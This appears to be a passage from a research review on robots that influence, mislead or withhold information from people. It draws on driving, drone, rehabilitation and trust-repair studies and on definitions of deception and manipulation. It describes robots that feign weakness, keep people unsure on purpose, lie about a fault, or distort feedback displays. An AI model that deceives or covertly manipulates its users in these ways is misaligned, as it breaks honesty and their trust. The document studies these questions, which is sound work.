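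Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At first, the car often got people to slow down. By the last meeting, the online participants were passing it significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. The ten drivers learned to anticipate and avoid the car, and got significantly further along the road in all three settings. These drivers had practised without the car until they could consistently reach expert scores, so they probably weren't just getting used to the simulator.

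The car's influence wore off because people changed how they responded to moves they had seen before. This happened even though the car's plan did not depend on a false belief about its objective.

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's plan influential if the robot expects more total reward from it than from its original plan and the person acts differently from their baseline when facing it. This definition doesn't depend on what the person believes, so it covers both a car that blocks a lane and a robot that feigns weakness. Taken literally, it doesn't require the person's change in behavior to cause the robot's gain, although the rest of the paper makes clear that they intend that requirement.

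### A hidden strategy that changes

Their remedy is to model the person at two speeds. A hidden variable z stands for the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. A second hidden variable, φ, stands for the rules by which they change strategy, such as becoming defensive when the car cuts in. With x for the physical state, as before:

u_h = π_h(x, z)

new z = g_short(x, u_r, u_h, z, φ)

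new φ = g_long(x, u_r, u_h, φ)

Suppose the car cuts in front of a driver, who brakes and becomes defensive, which is a change in z. After the fifth time, the driver speeds up instead of braking whenever the car drifts toward their lane. φ has now changed, and the same manoeuvre has the opposite effect.

The robot can see x but has to infer z and φ from how the person acts. This makes its problem a mixed-observability Markov decision process, which is the planning problem described earlier but with part of the state hidden. A robot that solves it can skip a merge today if merging would make the driver more aggressive in later meetings.

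Sagheb and colleagues derive earlier planners by simplifying this model. They get the leader-follower planner by removing φ and letting z be the robot's planned actions, which the person can see and responds to as well as possible. They get a second family of methods, which estimate the person's strategy from past meetings, by holding φ constant and having the robot plan as though it will learn the hidden variables at the next step. Because its plan assumes this information will arrive anyway, such a robot never acts just to find out more about the person.

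The paper lists Losey and Sadigh's work among the methods with a fixed model of the person. The trust-aware robot does plan around a changing belief, but the rule by which that belief changes is fixed. A trusting human still assumes the robot isn't trying to influence them, even after it has fooled them nine times. In the larger model, a person can become suspicious, which would be a change in φ.

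In one simulation, the driver began defensively, responding to the car, but turned aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six meetings. A crash made the driver defensive again. Over 100 meetings, the full planner slowed this driver more than the leader-follower planner did, and had fewer collisions. But Sagheb and colleagues had built these two modes into the full planner's model, so it only had to work out which one the driver was in.

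### A drone and a car

The full problem is often too hard to solve in real time, so the first study with people used a simplified planner. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone flew across their path. Here φ was the person's estimate of the drone's reward, and the drone maximized

its ordinary reward + λ × H(φ at the next step)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the drone is designed to avoid collisions, the entropy of that belief is 1 bit. At 90 percent confidence the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and at complete certainty it is 0. The designer sets λ, the weight given to keeping people unsure. In practice, the drone switched at random between a bold mode, where it gave way only to people who came very close, and a cautious mode, where it gave way from further off. A leader-follower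 drone, used for comparison, always gave way at the same distance.

Each person met each drone 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away than the predictable one. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but the increase in the time it spent backing away between the first eight meetings and the last eight was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The study is therefore better evidence that the drones differed than that influence decays. The time a drone spends backing away also depends on its own rule for giving way, and a drone in bold mode will back away less often even if people's behavior doesn't change.

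The second study is more convincing. Twenty people drove alongside three simulated cars, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the full planner and another used the leader-follower planner. The third also used the leader-follower planner, but with random noise added to its actions, which Sagheb and colleagues thought might stop people from anticipating them.

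All three cars influenced people at first, but only the full planner's car kept doing so. In both settings, drivers made significantly less progress against it than against either of the others. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. Participants found it harder to predict than the other two and said it made them change their driving more.

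The noise did not preserve the car's influence, probably because a driver needs to know whether the car will cut in, not its exact steering angle. Drivers can still predict whether it will cut in when its steering varies around the same plan.

### Weighing influence against trust

Neither study asked people whether they trusted the robot. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) did so in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, and built a controller that weighs trust against influence when merging into a human driver's lane.

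The controller keeps the two speeds but gives the variables narrower meanings. The fast one, z, is how much the driver cares about progress and about safety at this moment. The slow one, φ, is the driver's belief about whether the car gives way, and it carries over from one merge to the next. A φ of 0 means that the driver is sure the car will push in, and a φ of 1 means that they are sure it will yield. At each step, the controller does the following:

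1. It considers 20 candidate values of φ, each with 50 candidate strategies, and gives more weight to the strategies that best explain the driver's recent actions.
2. It reweights the candidates for φ by how well their strategies fit, and by what the driver has just seen the car do, such as how fast it closed the gap. It assumes that φ drifts slowly while z moves quickly toward the strategy that φ implies.
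3. It samples 100 possible sequences of actions, five steps long, and predicts the driver's response and the resulting φ for each.
4. It scores the sequences by their effect on the driver's belief and all but rules out any that carry too much risk of a collision or a failed merge.

The belief score is a cost, so lower is better:

cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H(φ))² + 0.2 × φ²

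trust cost = 0.9 × H(φ)² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

H(φ) is 1 when the driver thinks the car is equally likely to yield or push in, and 0 when they are certain either way. When β is 0, the influence cost is lowest if the driver is sure the car will yield. When β is 1, it is lowest, at about 0.03, if the driver sees roughly a one-in-three chance that the car will yield. It rises to 0.8 if the driver is sure the car will push in, and to 1.0 if they are sure it will yield.

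An adaptive version switches between the two extremes, setting β to 1 if fewer than 60 percent of the last five merges succeeded or if φ is above 0.7, and back to 0 once neither is true.

Thirty people each drove through 20 merges with each version, then rated it on a scale from 1 to 7. The median ratings were:

| Version | Trust | Comfort | Feeling tense or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (β = 0) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
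| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence (β = 1) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

With the trust version, drivers learned that the car would give way, and they made more progress as the merges went on. The influence and adaptive versions both held drivers back, with no significant difference between the two. People trusted the adaptive version significantly more than the influence version, but its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and they felt just as tense with it.

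### Was it the uncertainty?

The influence version makes drivers less sure what the car will do and nudges them toward expecting it to push in. To separate these effects in simulation, Mun and colleagues built a version that kept the nudge but rewarded certainty, so that its ideal driver was sure the car would push in. Simulated drivers made 1962.64 units of progress against this version and 1957.66 against the trust version, but only 1533.74 against the influence version. Mun and colleagues conclude that influence depends on predictability, not on the direction of the belief.

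The result depends heavily on how they programmed the simulated driver. Drawing on the earlier finding that people exploit predictable robots, they made the driver cautious when the entropy of its belief about whether the car would yield was above 0.75, and aggressive when the entropy stayed below 0.70 for six steps. Entropy is below 0.70 when the driver puts the chance of the car yielding above about 81 percent or below about 19 percent. So a simulated driver who was nearly certain that the car would push in became aggressive, although a real driver in that position would have good reason to slow down.

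The version that rewarded certainty may also have made the driver certain of the wrong thing. If the driver starts out expecting the car to yield, their belief has to pass through maximum uncertainty before they can expect the opposite. With the trust version's weights, the penalty is only 0.1 at φ = 1 but more than 0.9 at φ = 0.5. A planner that looks five steps ahead could easily leave the driver expecting the car to yield.

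No participant drove against this version. The influence version was both less predictable and more assertive than the trust version, so the human study can't show which difference made participants yield.

### Keeping people unsure, or making them wrong

An optimistic robot aims to make the person certain of one taught objective, θ̃, which means zero entropy in the person's belief, even if θ̃ is false. The drone aimed to maximize that entropy, and the two methods fail for different reasons.

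A person may drop a false belief whenever the robot does something that θ̃ can't explain, but uncertainty can persist however long they watch. After 25 meetings, someone might correctly conclude that the drone picks its mode at random and still not know what it will do next time. If the drone also published its odds, its behaviour would not count as deceptive under Ahmadi and colleagues' definition. But it did not publish them, and its reward encouraged it to hide its objective.

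Uncertainty also gives the robot less precise influence. It tends to make people cautious, which helps a car get them to yield. But in the plate game, a cautious person stays seated. Suppose the penalty for both carrying at once is 20 points. In the last step, the person gains 1 point by bringing two plates while the robot is idle, so they will stay seated if they see more than a 5 percent chance that the robot will carry. An unpredictable robot would therefore get no help. The person will bring two plates only if they are confident that the robot will do nothing.

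In the load-sharing game, uncertainty about the robot's push doesn't change how hard the person pushes, because their best response depends only on the robot's average push. The person pushes 0.4 whether the robot always pushes 0.2 or chooses at random between 0.1 and 0.3, but choosing at random lowers the robot's own reward from −0.20 to −0.22.

The driving and drone studies therefore provide little evidence of how long a taught objective would last, because none of them taught people a particular false objective and then measured how long they kept believing it.

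### After the person finds out

A false belief can also end abruptly, when the person realizes that the robot misled them on purpose. In the bottle-grabbing game, one deceptive round lowered trust. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati studied how people respond after a robot breaks a promise, and whether the robot can regain their trust (*I Don't Believe You*, 2019).

Eighty-two people played a tablet game against a small humanoid robot, each side shooting asteroids for points. Before the third round, the robot promised not to freeze the player's spaceship, but then it did. With some players it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. After the round, it either apologized or denied freezing the ship.

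In the next round, each player could freeze the robot's ship or take a different power-up that was worth more points on average. Freezing the robot therefore usually meant giving up points, and many of those who did it said they wanted to get back at the robot. These are the shares of players who froze it:

| | Robot apologized | Robot denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Said it hit the wrong button | 14.3% | 28.6% |
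| Celebrated | 30.0% | 60.0% |

Players were more likely to retaliate when the robot had celebrated than when it had claimed a mistake, but this difference was gone by their next two chances to retaliate. At the end, players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. The average was 3.54 when it had claimed a mistake and apologized, 2.73 when it had claimed a mistake and then denied everything, and 2.88 when it had celebrated and then apologized. The robot broke its promise to every player, and nobody rated it beforehand, so the study can compare these attempts to repair trust but can't show how much of the lost trust any of them restored.

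The more strongly players agreed that the robot had lied to them, the less they trusted it (r = −0.56). Players who saw it celebrate and then apologize agreed more strongly that it had lied (6.50 on average) than those who saw it celebrate and then deny everything (5.05).

The wrong-button story was untrue, since the researchers had programmed the robot to freeze every player. The robot that people retaliated against least had deceived them a second time. Sebo and colleagues urge caution about such repairs and cite earlier research on people, in which a denial later exposed as a lie reduced trust in the speaker more than an apology would have. A robot that pretends to be weak could make a similar excuse if someone caught it easily carrying two plates, by claiming that a fault had made it bring only one before.

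Denial was also a poor repair strategy in other experiments. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, compared apology, denial and compensation in the laboratory. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two, whether the robot's failure was one of competence or integrity. Failures of integrity did more harm to people's moral trust in the robot, while failures of competence affected their trust in its performance.

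Trust is harder to repair after repeated breaches. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a study in which a robot violated people's trust three times. Apologies, explanations, promises and denials all failed to fully restore people's view of the robot's ability or integrity, and denials did worst. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that such results may occur because repeated violations leave no time for trust to recover. This work covers broken trust in general, so it is only indirect evidence about people who discover a deception.

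*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* points out that if a robot can't do a task any better than before, an effective trust repair will lead people to trust it when they shouldn't.

The damage may also spread beyond the robot. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* compared people's reactions to different kinds of robot deception. Participants particularly disapproved of hidden-state deception, in which a robot conceals an ability or state, as the plate-carrying robot does. They also tended to see others besides the robot as part of this kind of deception, but not of the other kinds.

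## Can being misled leave the person better off?

Being misled doesn't always hurt people. In the table-pushing simulation, the person's costs were lower when the robot pulled the table the wrong way, because the pull corrected a mistaken belief they started with. A broader argument comes from physical rehabilitation, the use that Losey and Sadigh had in mind, where a patient who does more of the work than they would have chosen may recover better.

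### Patients who let the robot do the work

Many rehabilitation robots support a patient's arm or leg while the patient practises a movement, and patients often respond by doing less themselves. Researchers call this slacking, which *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when the error in the movement is small.

In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) measured slacking in people whose left arm was weak after a stroke. The patients followed a moving target on a screen while a robotic exoskeleton helped to hold up the weak arm. The robot learned from their errors how much help they needed, and gradually withdrew it when the errors were small. Without distraction, the 13 patients included in the analysis held up about half of the arm's weight. When they also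 had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen, their effort halved, the robot took on roughly another quarter of the weight, and their vertical error doubled.

One explanation is that the motor system minimizes the sum of an error term and an effort term. The load-sharing game has the same form, and there too the person pushes less when they expect more help.

*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites a clinical study in which patients who slacked more recovered less. That is only a correlation, but the paper also notes that robotic training does not appreciably improve movement when patients are completely passive. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* mentions only two trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot that did nothing about slacking, and in the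 other the robot moved patients' wrists for them.

A robot could leave patients more to do by pretending to be weak, but it could also openly help less, which wouldn't require them to believe anything false. For example, *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* describes robots that help only when a patient's performance falls below an acceptable level. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, two patients used a robot that adjusted its help to how well they moved, and the help they needed didn't increase over five trials.

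### Making a push look weaker than it was

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University misled patients by changing what they saw on a screen. *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation*, from the university's Robotics Institute, explains that people who repeat a task tend to aim for the level they reached last time. If the screen makes their performance look lower than it was, they work harder until it shows the usual level. Suppose a patient normally presses with 2 newtons. If the screen gradually comes to show only 80 percent of the real force, the patient has to press with 2.5 newtons to see the usual reading.

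The researchers first measured the smallest change in force that people could reliably notice, then distorted the display gradually. These are the results from the project's summary and from Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2004), in *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired*:

| | Smallest noticeable change in force | Increase in force under distortion |
|---|---|---|
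| Young adults | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| Elderly adults | 31.0% | 72.5% |
| One person with a motor impairment | 46.0% | 97.7% |

The young and elderly adults did not detect the distortion, even though their force rose by more than the smallest change they could notice. They also seem to have judged their effort by the screen. Brewer, Fagan and colleagues (2005) found in *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* that the displayed force accounted for 99 percent of the variation in people's effort ratings, even when the display was wrong.

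An optimistic robot gives people a false belief about the robot, whereas this display gives them a false belief about themselves. That could be useful if they already underestimate what they can do. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006), in *Initial Therapeutic Results of Visual Feedback Manipulation in Robotic Rehabilitation*, treated three patients for six weeks. The patients began each session performing below their ability. All three exceeded their starting performance with the manipulated feedback, and all had better function after the treatment. But the study had no comparison group, and the manipulation included what the researchers call "progression" as well as distortion, so the study can't show how much the distortion contributed.

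Controlled experiments have been less encouraging, though they tested a different distortion, which makes people's errors look larger. In *Does visual error augmentation offer advantages during bimanual therapy in individuals poststroke?*, Celian, Puzzi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 38 stroke survivors to practise with either accurate feedback or a display that magnified the vertical error of the weaker arm 1.3 times. After nine sessions over three weeks, scores on a 66-point scale of arm movement had risen by an average of 2.2 points across both groups, less than the 5.2 usually considered the minimum for a clinically meaningful improvement. The group with magnified errors did not improve significantly more than the other group (p = 0.069), although the trial was small.

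An earlier trial by the same laboratory found an advantage for magnified errors, and its participants didn't know about the magnification. But the robot also pushed on the arm, so the benefit may have come from the real forces rather than the false picture. In Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky (2007), *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation*, 51 healthy adults practised a pinching movement. Magnifying one finger's error could shift people's improvement toward that finger, but they did not learn the whole movement any faster.

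There is good evidence that a false display can make people push harder, but much weaker evidence that they recover better because of it.

### What the extra effort has to be worth

The load-sharing game can show when a misled patient would benefit. Let θ be 1 for both players, and suppose each unit of the person's effort also brings recovery worth k points. The person slacks, meaning they choose their push as if k were zero.

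As before, a robot that convinces the person it will barely help gets them to push 0.5 instead of 0.333. This raises their effort by 0.167 but lowers their ordinary reward by 0.090, so they are better off only if k is above 0.090/0.167, or about 0.54.

The robot gains from misleading the patient regardless of the value of k, so it would mislead both a patient who needed the exercise and a tired one who didn't, unless the designer also made its objective depend on that need.

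Now let k be 1, so that being misled does help the person, and compare it with a case in which the person knows the value of the exercise and acts on it:

| | Person's push | Robot's push | Person's total, including recovery | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest robot, person slacks | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | −0.222 |
| Robot misleads the person | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.188 | −0.125 |
| Honest robot, person counts recovery | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.194 | −0.056 |

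Here the honest arrangement is better for both of them than the deception. The case for misleading the patient holds only if the patient can't act on the truth. That may be so, because slacking is partly automatic and a person may slack while fully intending to work hard.

### Robots that withhold information

Losey later worked with two colleagues at Virginia Tech on the related question of whether a robot should ever hide something from a person who has exactly the same reward (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey 2023, *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*). Both know the reward, but the person doesn't know the robot's type, which in their examples is how much it can do. A "capable" robot can do more than a "confused" one.

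A robot is called opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whichever type the robot is. It is fully opaque if this holds whatever the person does. It is rationally opaque if this holds when the person acts optimally, though some other behaviour might lead the robot to reveal its type.

To find the best plan, they look ahead over physical states and beliefs together, as the planner for a trusting human does. Each choice's value is now an average over the robot's possible types, weighted by the probability the person assigns to each. The solution gives one action for the person, who can't tell the types apart, and a separate action for each type of robot.

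In their example, the person and the robot start at 0.6 and move together along a line from 0 to 2. They earn 1 point for finishing at the near block, at 0, and 2 points for finishing at the far block, at 2. At each of five steps, the person can move the pair by 0.2 in either direction or not at all. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, but a confused robot can only move the pair 0.1 to the left. The person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the robot is capable.

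If the person knew the robot was capable, both would go right at 0.3 per step and arrive on the fifth step. With a confused robot, a person who kept going right would get only as far as 1.1 and earn nothing. So going right throughout earns 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while going left always earns 1 point.

A capable robot does better to go left, as a confused robot would, than to move right to show what it can do. The far block takes all five steps to reach, so a person who needs several steps to become convinced will turn right too late. The capable robot goes left whatever the person does, which makes it fully opaque.

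If they start at 1.0 instead, the robot is only rationally opaque. A person acting optimally still goes left and learns nothing about which type the robot is. But if the person moves right, even though that isn't optimal, a capable robot joins in and heads for the far block, which reveals its type.

Full opacity is best here only because the person learns slowly from the robot's movements. Someone who could identify the robot after one step should start by moving right. If the robot moved right too, they could carry on to the far block. If it moved left, they would be at 0.7, with time to get back to the near block. This strategy earns an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. A truthful label on the robot would also raise the average to 1.2.

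Sagheb and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of this task and of a robot arm reaching for objects on a table. The best robot was opaque from more starting points when the interaction was shorter and when the person learned more slowly. Revealing the robot's type takes steps that the pair could have spent on the task, and it helps only in the steps left after the person has understood. When only a few steps were available, hiding it was sometimes best even when the simulated person learned as fast as possible.

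### Hiding is not the same as misleading

An opaque robot can still leave someone with a false belief, because the definition only requires the final belief to be the same for both types of robot. In the block example, the person takes every move to the left as evidence that the robot is confused. By the end they are certain of it, even if the robot is capable.

However, the false belief doesn't help the pair. The person would already have gone left at 20 percent, so the pair would have earned the same 1 point without the change in belief. The plate-carrying robot, by contrast, leaves a plate behind to change the person's mind, and is worse off for doing so if the person doesn't get up.

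The two robots also have different incentives. A robot that shares the person's reward, like the bottle-clearing robot of Nikolaidis and colleagues, can't gain by making a person who acts optimally believe something false. The paper therefore supports a robot that doesn't stop to explain itself when time is short, but it doesn't by itself support one that deliberately misleads, especially when the robot's objective differs from the person's.

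### Forty-three people and two kinds of robot

Sagheb and colleagues then compared opaque robots with transparent ones, which received a bonus reward for actions that revealed their type. Thirty online participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time to pass another car, make a turn or park. Across the three tasks, people scored significantly higher with the opaque robot. In the individual tasks, the difference was significant for passing and turning.

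Another 13 people built towers of six blocks with a real robot arm, taking turns with it to add a block. A confused robot could lift only the small blocks. After each tower, participants said which type of robot they thought they had worked with. They were right 75 percent of the time with the transparent robot and 48 percent with the opaque one, about as good as guessing. They still scored higher with the opaque robot (p < 0.001). People did not clearly prefer one kind of robot in either study.

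The scoring favoured the opaque robot, though. The pair gained 0.5 points when they chose the same kind of block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while each tall block added only 0.1. Making all six blocks tall would add 0.6 points, less than the 1-point difference between a match and a mismatch. The opaque robot chose the same block whatever type of robot it was, so people could predict its next move and match it, even though they didn't know what it was capable of.

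The statistical tests also treated repeated trials by the same person as independent (the online test used 180 pairs of scores from 30 people), which can make results look more certain than they are. Neither study included a robot that told people its type.

### Who decides, and would honesty work as well?

*Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) uses "benevolent deception" to mean deception intended to benefit the user as well as the developer. This leaves open who judges the benefit. Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie to Me* treats an arm-therapy robot as an ethically clear case and quotes Adar as saying that people have mental blocks about how far they can move their arms. The three patients who began each session below their real ability fit that description.

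But a patient may also hold back because of pain or tiredness, or because they want to save their energy for something else. A robot that measures only force can't distinguish these reasons. Asking the patient may not reveal the reason either, if the display affects how hard they think they are working. The person whose force rose by 97.7 percent was also the least able to notice a change in force, so the patients who are easiest to mislead may be the least likely to notice that they are overdoing it.

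An honest prompt might achieve the same thing. Secoli and colleagues added a beep that sped up as the patient's arm moved further from the target. The beep gave patients accurate information and brought their effort and accuracy back close to their levels without the distraction. They still responded correctly to about as many of the symbols (63 percent with the beep and 65 percent without). The beep also increased their effort when there was no distraction. The experiment measured effort during short tasks, not recovery, and didn't compare the beep with a false display.

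Those who favour misleading patients can reply that people may learn differently when they aren't trying to. *Effect of explicit visual feedback distortion on human gait* argues that conscious changes may fade sooner than unintended ones, and that distortion may help patients do more than they can by deliberate effort. But its experiment suggests that unintended change doesn't require secrecy. Participants watched bar graphs of their steps, and their steps became uneven even though they knew the graphs were distorted and had been told to keep walking symmetrically.

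*Visual-Feedback Distortion in a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2006) likewise found that distortion still changed people's movements when they knew in advance that it might happen. A clinic could therefore ask patients for permission without losing the effect. Permission would answer much of the objection about who decides, if patients knew roughly how far the distortion might go and could stop at any time. It would not give them full control, since the walkers knew about the distortion and still couldn't keep their steps even.

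It is less clear whether a robot could still succeed in feigning weakness if it asked permission first. The distorted displays seem to affect how a person moves without the person having to conclude anything about the robot. The plate-carrying robot, however, relies on the person inferring that it has difficulty carrying plates, and someone who had agreed to be misled would have reason to doubt that.

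## When does influence become deception or manipulation?

Losey and Sadigh describe the robot that brings one plate as misleading the person, and perhaps manipulating them. Both words usually imply wrongdoing, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what they mean. Their disputes about deception are mostly over whether it must be intentional. They also disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden and whether it must bypass the person's reasoning.

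### Causing a false belief

The dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls this too broad, because a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. Many philosophers therefore add intention. The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

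A person can deceive others without making a statement, and so without lying, for example by faking a limp. Kant's example was packing a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. The robot's single plate works the same way.

Philosophers also disagree about whether leaving someone mistaken or uninformed counts as deception. Chisholm and Feehan counted it as deception to let someone keep a false belief, or to stop them from learning the truth, even unintentionally. Critics reply that a person who never learns the truth may be ignorant without having a false belief, like someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is.

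With a machine, it is unclear what intention and belief even mean. Ward and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), gave definitions that refer only to behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) traces their account to the philosophers Carson and Mahon. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim φ if

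1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as it would if it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose another plan had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

All three conditions hold for the plate-carrying robot with θ_r = 0.2 and a trusting human. The claim is that the robot's θ is above 1/3, which would make a second plate not worth carrying. This is false, and the robot knows it. The person acts on the claim by fetching two plates, but would have stayed seated had they known the truth. To test for intention, we can ask what the robot would do if the person were certain to fetch two plates in the second step whatever it did. The robot would then earn 4 − 0.8 = 3.2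 points by bringing two plates first, and only 2.8 by bringing one, so it brings one only to get the person to help.

A robot with θ between 1/3 and 1 really does dislike carrying, and would bring one plate even if help were guaranteed. The test for intention therefore identifies exactly the bluffing robots, those with θ between 1/7 and 1/3.

Other researchers leave intention out of their definitions. *AI Deception* (2025) calls a signal deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. An earlier survey, also called *AI Deception* (2023), defines deception as regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs, where the system is optimizing for something other than truth. Under this definition, the false belief doesn't have to benefit the system.

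Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, use a much broader definition, in which an agent deceives whenever it exploits what it knows about how an adversary's beliefs change, or how those beliefs affect its reward. Their example is a gang of robbers who first head toward the wrong bank so that the police won't set a trap at the right one. The definition makes sense between enemies, but between partners it would also cover a robot that chose its movements to teach someone the truth because a well-informed partner was more useful.

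### Four parts of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, since people can manipulate each other without creating false beliefs. It identifies incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four ideas that definitions of manipulation draw on.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if changing that person's behaviour or state of mind would raise its reward. In the plate game, the robot's action changes the person's belief, they go to the kitchen because of that belief, and the robot earns a point for every plate they bring back. An incentive alone isn't manipulation, because the system may never act on it.

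Carroll and colleagues cite Hal Ashton's test for intent, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. The robot that plans for a trusting human easily meets all four conditions. It could have brought two plates, it can see who goes to the kitchen, it calculates in advance what each action will lead the human to believe, and it gains 0.4 points.

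Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. In the plate game, that objective is θ_r.

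Harm is harder to determine because it requires a comparison. The person gets 4 points with a conservative robot and 2 with a bluffing one, so the bluff seems to leave them 2 points worse off. But a person with no robot would carry all four plates and also end up with 4 − 2 = 2. Compared with having no robot, the bluff does no harm, but it removes the entire benefit of the robot's help. Carroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty with content recommendation systems, where it isn't clear what a user's preferences should be compared with.

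### Does manipulation bypass reason?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most philosophical accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Subliminal advertising would clearly bypass reason if it worked as people imagine.

The plate-carrying robot, by contrast, succeeds only if the person notices the single plate, works out what it implies about the robot, and chooses sensibly on that basis. This fits the philosopher Massimo Renzo's account, in which manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons in order to make them act on the wrong ones. The distorted displays used with rehabilitation patients come closer to bypassing reason, since they changed people's movements even when people knew about the distortion.

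*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation. On this view, a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that an AI system may not intend to trick anyone, in which case the account would miss cases that look like manipulation.

Michael Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of negligence. A manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This may apply to the planner even when it is honest. With θ_r = 0.1, the robot brings two plates and the person learns that carrying is easy for it, but the robot shows them the truth only because a bluff would have brought it less reward. On Klenk's account, the fault would lie in how the robot chooses its actions, whether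 or not it misleads anyone.

### Five cases compared

The table applies five definitions to cases from earlier sections. The last column follows a strict approach, reported by Carroll and colleagues, that counts all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not.

| Case | Causing a false belief, intended or not | Deception as Ward and colleagues define it | Covert influence | Bypassing reason | Any intentional influence |
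|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open commitment | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Optimistic plan, if the robot plants the belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trust-aware plan that misleads | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opaque robot | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Rational person with a justified but wrong belief | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

A robot that openly commits to carrying nothing doesn't mislead anyone, but the person still ends up with 2 points, the same as with the bluff. Some philosophers would still call this manipulation, because they count pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging and emotional blackmail are pressure of this kind, and both are done openly. The strict approach also covers the open commitment, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it covers much else too. For example, it covers a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, which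 is useful only because it influences what the student believes.

The optimistic plan is hard to classify because Losey and Sadigh leave out the teaching step. Suppose the person already believes, wrongly, that the robot hates carrying plates. Once they start carrying, the robot's best response is to stay idle, and it would do so even if their help were guaranteed. By the test for intention, the robot isn't idle in order to influence them, so it doesn't deceive them, though it does take advantage of a mistake it did not cause. Chisholm and Feehan would still call this deception, since the robot lets the person keep the false belief.

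A trust-aware robot deceives only if it moves the person's belief away from the truth. In the table-pushing simulation, the person's estimate of θ_r was far too low, and the robot raised it by pulling backward. That influence was covert, but it wasn't deceptive about θ_r if the estimate stayed below the true value.

The opaque robot in the block-reaching example leaves the person certain that it is less capable than it is. But it would have gone left even if the person had been certain to go left too, so it did not intend to influence them. The two surveys called *AI Deception* seem to disagree about whether this robot is deceptive. It isn't under the 2025 definition, because the false belief doesn't change what the person does. It could be under the 2023 definition, because the robot regularly creates a false belief while trying to reach a block. In the tower-building study, people could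 only guess at the opaque robot's type, which is closer to not knowing the type than to having a false belief about it.

### When the person reasons correctly

The last case in the table resembles a war game that Sahbane and colleagues use to illustrate their definition. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The defender chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

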